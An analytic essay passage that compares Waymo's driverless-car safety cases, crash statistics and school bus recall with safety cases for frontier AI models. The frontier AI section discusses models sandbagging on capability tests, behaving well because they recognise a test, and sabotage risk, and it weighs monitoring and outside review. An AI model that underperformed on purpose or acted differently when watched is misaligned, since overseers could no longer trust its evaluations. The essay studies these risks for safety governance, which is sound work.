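Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, objects to the standard that Waymo is trying to meet, absence of unreasonable risk (AUR). In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) argues that AUR means only that a car isn't dangerous enough to recall, and that acceptable safety requires more. He compares the difference to that between non-toxic and edible food. The ISO definition of AUR appeals to society's moral standards, so it can be read more strictly than Koopman reads it. But his reading is close to American law, under which a safety defect is one that creates an unreasonable risk.

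*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* traces the problem to the vocabulary of existing standards, which emphasises identified hazards and retains assumptions made for machines that people supervise. A driverless car in open traffic will meet hazards that nobody listed, and it has no driver to deal with them.

Another concern is that averages can hide uneven risk. Besides their conditions on shifted risk and negligent driving, Koopman and Widen want a driverless car to conform to industry safety standards and meet regulatory limits on fine-grained risks. As an example of uneven risk, Koopman (2024) notes that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by the San Francisco Fire Department, or 15 percent, took place in the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. But one can't tell whether residents faced more risk per mile without knowing how many miles the cars drove there.

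Waymo largely agrees that averages aren't enough. Favarò and colleagues argue that there is no need to choose between aggregate statistics and standards for individual events, and their criteria for traffic rules and vulnerable road users directly address some of Koopman's concerns. The remaining disagreement is about how to combine the conditions. Koopman and Widen require every condition to hold, so a fleet that drives negligently fails however few people it injures. Waymo's board weighs the results together, and the published process doesn't specify which shortfalls the board may never excuse.

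### Crash rates

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison with human drivers in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used the crash reports that companies have had to file with NHTSA since 2021. To exclude minor crashes that a human driver would never report, the researchers read the narratives in these reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side.

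The study had 736 usable incidents from July 2021 to December 2024, involving several companies. The researchers judged 159 of them to be reportable or possibly reportable. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles of driving. Data on human drivers' crashes came from police records for the same urban areas and years. The study excluded freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars didn't yet operate.

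| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Waymo car hits the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another car hits Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

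Waymo's overall rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 3 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there still gives a reduction of about two thirds, so the mix of cities doesn't explain the result. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are too uncertain to show whether Waymo had shifted risk onto them. The absence of deaths doesn't mean much either, since human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over that distance.

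Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and both the narratives and the mileage came from Waymo. The injury comparison also favours cars that often travel empty, because they have fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 had nobody inside. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles in the state without a passenger. Teoh and colleagues add that beating the human average doesn't make a fleet "safe", because that average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer "on a limited scale".

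Waymo's own data run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million driverless miles. By Waymo's count, its cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the about 58 expected of human drivers. They had 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. Seven injury crashes involved pedestrians, against an expected 93, and nine involved cyclists, against an expected 65. These figures are much better evidence than the IIHS study that Waymo hasn't made the streets more dangerous for pedestrians or cyclists as groups. They can't rule out a higher risk in one neighbourhood or for children.

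The two analyses use very different benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and riskier. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment, and they leave out minor injuries that Waymo counts in full. Both analyses still put Waymo's overall injury crash rate about 80 percent below the human rate, which makes it unlikely that the choice of benchmark produced the whole advantage.

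Outsiders can compare these outcomes with human driving but not with Waymo's predictions, because the data include no predicted rates for any release. Vehicles running a release could crash twice as often as its reviewers expected and still have a crash rate far below the human average.

### The school bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, since children may be crossing. An Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car passing one in September 2025, according to The Robot Report. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

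NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the fault to an interaction between two parts of the software. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the road.

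Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. Its monitoring detected an event on September 22 that staff later recognised as the first known case, and engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On October 30 the company's Field Safety Committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule, and all 3,067 affected systems had it by November 17. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. The Safety Board decided on a formal recall on December 2, after a review that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

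Austin's school district counted 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked the company to suspend service around schools, but Waymo believed the fixes were sufficient and declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes a case in Austin on January 12, 2026. The Waymo car stopped and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. TÜV SÜD had also audited Waymo's remote assistance programme and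 confirmed that its policies and practices followed industry guidance.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The rate of incidents could still have fallen, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the period after the fix was much longer. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA hasn't disclosed the total. Waymo says that it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The later incidents show that the fix didn't end the problem,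 and the January case suggests that there was more than one cause.

These violations are consistent with the low crash rate, because illegally passing a school bus usually doesn't cause a collision. Austin's schools recorded 19 passes and Atlanta's recorded six. If one illegal pass in a thousand ended with the car hitting a child, there would be a 97.5 percent chance that these 25 added nothing to the crash statistics. The passes would still be dangerous, and every car in the fleet had the same fault.

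The crash record is good evidence that Waymo's approvals have, overall, put cars on the road that crash much less than people do, but weak evidence that the review catches a specific new fault. The criterion on traffic rules is meant to catch faults like the one involving stopped school buses, yet the August release passed. The scenarios may not have triggered the interaction, or the score may have stayed within its target; the reason isn't in the recall report. The gradual rollout also didn't catch the fault before broad deployment, probably because a car meets few stopped school buses in a few weeks. Field monitoring did find it, and Waymo fixed that version of it within eight weeks of the first known event. But NHTSA's query now concerns Waymo's judgement that the fix was sufficient, which, like the approval, was a prediction about how a release would behave.

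Other problems have surfaced in service. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road but not stop. Another 2026 recall covers software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. NHTSA reported that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. The 2025 paper describes this kind of ODD control.

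In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica at drop-off time. Waymo told NHTSA that the injuries were minor. The collision counts as one injury crash in the crash statistics, whether or not a careful driver would have slowed enough to avoid it.

### Rules that would require a safety case

NHTSA acted in these cases only after deployment. By early 2026, there were state, federal and international proposals to require a safety case. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, had proposed in April 2025 that companies submit one. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a U.S. House bill, would require developers to prepare one. In January 2026, a working party of the UN's vehicle regulations forum approved a draft global regulation that included a safety case among its requirements.

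Such rules can differ greatly in what they let a regulator do. If a regulator only checks that a safety case exists, it would learn little more than TÜV SÜD's audit established. A regulator that can read the case, question its thresholds and demand changes after a failure could have asked Waymo which test was supposed to catch the school bus fault and why that test missed it.

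## Safety cases for frontier AI models

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also have to decide when a new system is safe enough to release. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers use a safety case to make this decision. Developers would argue that the system's chance of causing a catastrophe in a given setting over a given period is below a set threshold, such as 0.1 percent.

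Clymer and colleagues draw on sources from older industries, including a review of safety cases in six British industries, a risk matrix from civil aviation, the British nuclear regulator's assessment principles and the inquiry into the Nimrod crash. They do not cite Waymo, UL 4600 or any other work on driverless cars.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of a safety case from the British Defence Standard 00-56. It cites Waymo's 2023 framework three times, but only as an example of another industry's use of safety cases. It also cites Philip Koopman's book on autonomous vehicle safety for the advice to keep a safety case up to date and track signs of risk after release, and mentions UL 4600 as an example of guidance for writing and reviewing safety cases.

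*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research programme in 2024. Four of the institute's staff co-wrote *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) with researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues say that templates developed mainly for autonomous transport vehicles influenced the structure of their own. Bloomfield and colleagues, not Waymo, wrote those earlier templates in 2021, two years before Waymo published its framework.

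Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments by what keeps a model from causing a catastrophe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause one even with every restriction removed. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause one but reliably won't. In a deference argument, credible AI advisers say the model is safe. Other arguments rely on measures that contain the model. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments, which they could already test, and to need other arguments as models became more capable.

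### An argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues chose cyberattacks for their safety case template because researchers understood the near-term risks fairly well. The template's top claim is that deploying a model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. They set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably measure a frontier model's risk against one.

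The claim then divides into one about conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and one about novel attacks. Nobody can test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer relies on watching for novel attacks after release. For conventional attacks, the developer lists scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker has some technical skill but little or no security training, such as a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks, looking for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

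Since testers can't attack a real power grid, they use proxy tasks, which are safer tasks meant to predict the dangerous ability. The proxy tasks here are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. To set the pass marks, evaluators measure how well people at each skill level do with only an internet search. Suppose non-experts solve 10 percent of the tasks and apprentices solve 40 percent. The claim holds if non-experts using the model stay below 40 percent, so even a rise from 10 to 39 percent would pass.

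A low score is informative only if the testers brought out the model's full ability. They have to try different prompts, give the model tools and fine-tune it on worked solutions until further effort brings little improvement. They also have to rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Goemans and colleagues list possible "defeaters" for the main steps, meaning reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

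| Claim | Support | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring, with plans to revise the case or withdraw the model | Harm spreads too fast, or the developer won't withdraw a profitable model |
| The scenarios cover the conventional attacks that matter | Risk analysis and outside experts | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| The tasks and pass marks predict real attacks | Experiments with people of known skill, and expert judgement | Evaluators choose tasks the model does badly, or combined scores miss how skills interact |
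| The tests brought out the model's full ability | Fine-tuning, records of what testers tried, and independent review | Attackers have better data or methods, or fine-tuning misses a hidden ability |

Goemans and colleagues reason that the developer doesn't have to test every scenario, because a model that can't help with the easiest harmful attacks probably can't help with harder ones. But an expert may get more out of a model than a beginner can, for example by building it into an automated attack tool. They therefore also want tests in which the model works as an agent with little human help.

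The template treats each claim as either true or false, which Goemans and colleagues recognise as a limitation. Suppose the conclusion depends on ten independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true. The chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. A false claim needn't lead to a catastrophe, but to keep the total risk below 0.1 percent, the developer would need a separate argument that the chance of a catastrophe in the other 40 percent of cases is below 1 in 400.

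### Whether 2026 models can support the claim

A developer can't credibly make this argument for the leading models of 2026. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes how attackers used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, and finds that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and in greater depth, with fewer resources. The cases involved its small Haiku models as well as the larger Sonnet and Opus models.

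Anthropic measures this help by speed, scale and depth, not by the template's skill levels, so its cases don't directly show that a data analyst can now perform like an apprentice. But the top claim covers all cyber risk, and an attacker who learns nothing new can still do more harm by attacking ten times as many targets. Goemans and colleagues had already named larger and more frequent attacks as a gap in their template. A developer might still be able to make an inability argument for a weaker model if it also tested for those effects.

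Developers are also running out of tests to support inability arguments. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning that its models did too well for the scores to be informative. When a model passes a test of a dangerous ability, the developer can no longer use that test to show that the model lacks it.

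A model's failure on a test may not prove much either. Google DeepMind has argued that a model lacked the stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) needed to cause severe harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that Barrett and colleagues found that the proxy tasks used as evidence only weakly confirmed the argument's stronger claims.

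### What carries over from driverless cars

Some of Waymo's approach has a clear counterpart in frontier AI. Developers can write down acceptance criteria before they see results, state the uses and safeguards that a safety case assumes, and check after release whether its claims still hold. Buhl and colleagues suggest, for example, that a developer whose case relies on a model refusing harmful requests should track how often it refuses them.

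They also recommend stating when a safety case expires. In their example, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the model's abilities exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Safety engineers call a case dynamic if its owners keep revising it in response to such changes. Revising a case only helps if the developer can still change or withdraw the system. Waymo could send a software fix for the school bus fault to its whole fleet, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it can't withdraw any copies other people have made.

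Waymo's operational design domain has no good equivalent for frontier AI models. Waymo can exclude dense fog or a whole city, but a general-purpose model may have millions of users who ask it for almost anything. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may have to limit safety cases for more capable models to specific applications. Users can also extend a model's abilities by connecting it to new tools, and some look for ways around its safeguards. Waymo's cars also encounter people who behave badly, but most road users aren't trying to make them crash.

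Frontier AI models also lack a benchmark like the human crash rate. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes comparative arguments, which infer that a system is safe because it is no worse than a baseline. For a language model, the baseline could be an older model or what people can do with an internet search. This comparison can show how much risk a new model adds, but there is no data on AI-assisted catastrophes similar to the decades of data on the harm that human drivers cause.

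Experience from deployment can't show that a frontier model meets a threshold for very rare catastrophes. Buhl and colleagues give an example threshold of a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the 3/N rule used for Waymo's early mileage, it would take 30 million years without such an event to show with 95 percent confidence that a model meets this threshold. Running millions of copies wouldn't reduce that time, because the threshold applies to the whole deployment. The evidence therefore has to come from tests and from an understanding of how the model works.

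A capable language model might behave well in those tests only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Waymo's simulations may misrepresent traffic, but Waymo doesn't have to allow for software that drives carefully for that reason. Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to sandbag. Developers can't assume that this is still true, and Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic risk from misaligned models in August 2026.

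### Risk reports and outside review

By October 2024, four of the 16 companies that had agreed to publish a safety framework had done so. These company-wide policies for managing catastrophic risks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards a model would need if it exceeded them. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case has to show that a developer followed its framework and explain why doing so makes a model safe enough. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their frameworks.

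Developers who sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, must produce something close to a safety case. They have to report to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

Anthropic's risk reports also have much of the structure of a safety case. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was "very low but not negligible". It showed the full text to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and asked both whether the cuts to the public version were justified. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, organises its discussion of sabotage into numbered claims with evidence under each.

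The 186-page August report covers several separate threats. It raises the risk rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and keeps the rating for automated research at "low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, according to the company, AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

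A safety case has to show that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, whereas these reports estimate the company's risks at intervals. A "low" rating doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable, just as Waymo's crash rate doesn't by itself establish the absence of unreasonable risk. To judge whether Anthropic should have released a given model, a reader in August would also have needed an argument about how much risk the model's benefits justify.

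METR's reviews go further than TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo because they assess the conclusions as well as the process. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that a report on the Claude Opus 4.6 model generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

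That criticism is independent, but METR relies on Anthropic for access to confidential material and cannot stop a release. Its criticism of the February report came only in May, too late to affect decisions the company had already made. METR also tried a more independent approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which it made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

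A reviewer also needs to check that safeguards operate as described. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping people make biological weapons hadn't run on conversations with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the failure in August, and the February report came out during those eleven months. Waymo's credibility assessment covers this sort of problem under implementation, but such an assessment would catch it only if someone checked whether the filters were running.

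The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August report because Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed alarming information. This judgement assumed that the company wasn't leaving out the worst of it. Outside reviewers can test that assumption only if they can ask for material that the company hasn't offered.

### Objections and replies

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This is close to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. A team that only has to estimate the risk can more easily report that it has risen, as Anthropic did in August. But a risk report can also be reassuring without enough evidence, as METR's criticism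 of the February report shows. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

They complain that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. In AI safety cases, developers tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers found no dangerous behaviour. They say developers should also explain, for example, how they filtered the training data and why they chose a particular design. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which Habli wrote with other colleagues, similarly calls for a case that covers the whole system and its social setting.

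This criticism is fair of the cyber template, which concentrates on deployment, but less so of Buhl and colleagues, who tell developers to begin the safety case when they plan a training run. Records of good design decisions also can't replace tests of a frontier model, because nobody understands these models nearly as well as engineers understand an aircraft engine. A developer may filter its training data carefully and still not know what the model has learned.

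Feakins and colleagues also find a flaw in the cyber template. The template supports the claim about novel attacks with evidence of monitoring and emergency plans, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. Monitoring can detect a new kind of attack but can't show that there won't be one, so a developer would have to show that it could detect and stop an attack before the harm became unacceptable. Goemans and colleagues recognise that this might fail, but leave the solution to whoever writes a full safety case.

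Another dispute concerns "risk cases", in which outside experts argue that a system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to read one alongside every safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that people first proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that risk cases and safety cases would work badly together. A risk case would give somebody a reason to look for evidence that a developer's staff might explain away.

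The hardest problem is deciding how much risk to accept. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a tiny chance of ending human civilisation, the severity, and therefore the risk, would seem infinite. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm counts as infinite, no cost is ever disproportionate and the principle would forbid every release, so someone must first set a finite limit. Nuclear and offshore operators work under regulators and established standards, but Feakins and colleagues find that frontier AI still lacks comparable standards from which developers could derive safety requirements.
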